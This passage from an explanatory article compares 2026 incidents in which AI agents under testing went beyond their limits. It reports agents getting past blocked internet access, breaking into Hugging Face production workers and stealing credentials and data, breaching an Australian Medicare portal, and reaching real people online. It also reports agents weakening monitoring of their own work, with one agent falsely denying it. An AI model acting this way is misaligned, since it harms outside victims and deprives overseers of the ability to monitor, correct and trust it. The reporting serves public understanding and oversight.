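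Anthropic published its own assessment the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It also counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped, and notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

### How unusual were the conditions?

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Deliberately open |
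| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
| Model mainly responsible | Unreleased research model | Claude Mythos 5 |
| What agents reached | 41 Hugging Face production workers, private code and data, other services' users | A real maintainer and other people online |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | AISI's security team |
| From first intrusion or unsanctioned action to the tester's alarm | 8 days | Up to 3 days |
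| Outcome | Agents stole credentials and data | Most serious attempts failed, no known harm |

In both cases, safeguards were disabled, the tasks were very hard and the agents could keep going for a long time. An ordinary customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would rarely encounter all three conditions together. OpenAI also ran an exceptionally large number of agents. The figures of 9 runs in 43 and 700 agents in 1,200 are therefore not estimates of how often models misbehave in everyday use.

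Some of the conditions are common, however. Office workers often give agents impossible tasks by forgetting to attach a file or asking for a page that no longer exists. OpenAI's incident started with a spreadsheet whose links didn't open. Criminals can recreate the other conditions. They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, connect it to the internet and run many copies, and they have no reason to stop them.

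The Hugging Face and AISI incidents seem unlikely to have been stunts to show off powerful products, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered about this. In the Hugging Face case, the victim raised the alarm and went to the FBI before OpenAI had made the connection. AISI has no product to sell, and it had to admit that its own test had targeted strangers.

### Other disclosed cases

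Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Claude therefore had much better reason than Mythos 5 did at AISI to treat its targets as simulated. Anthropic then searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is a useful check, but Anthropic designed the search after studying those four incidents, so it may be worse at finding different ones.

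OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is a problem even if the agent did little, because an operator that doesn't know about a breach can't check what the intruder read or block the route it used.

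Later in October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. One agent then falsely denied doing so. In ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company suggests this may have been harmless over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation. Neither case harmed outsiders, but both matter for OpenAI's plans, which depend heavily on monitoring.

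These disclosures don't show how often such incidents happen. Developers choose what to publish and can publish only what they have found, so a company that searches its records thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't search at all.

### The European Commission's response

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

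Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear whether these powers apply to the incidents, because the Act exempts some research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell, so it may be among the hardest to regulate.
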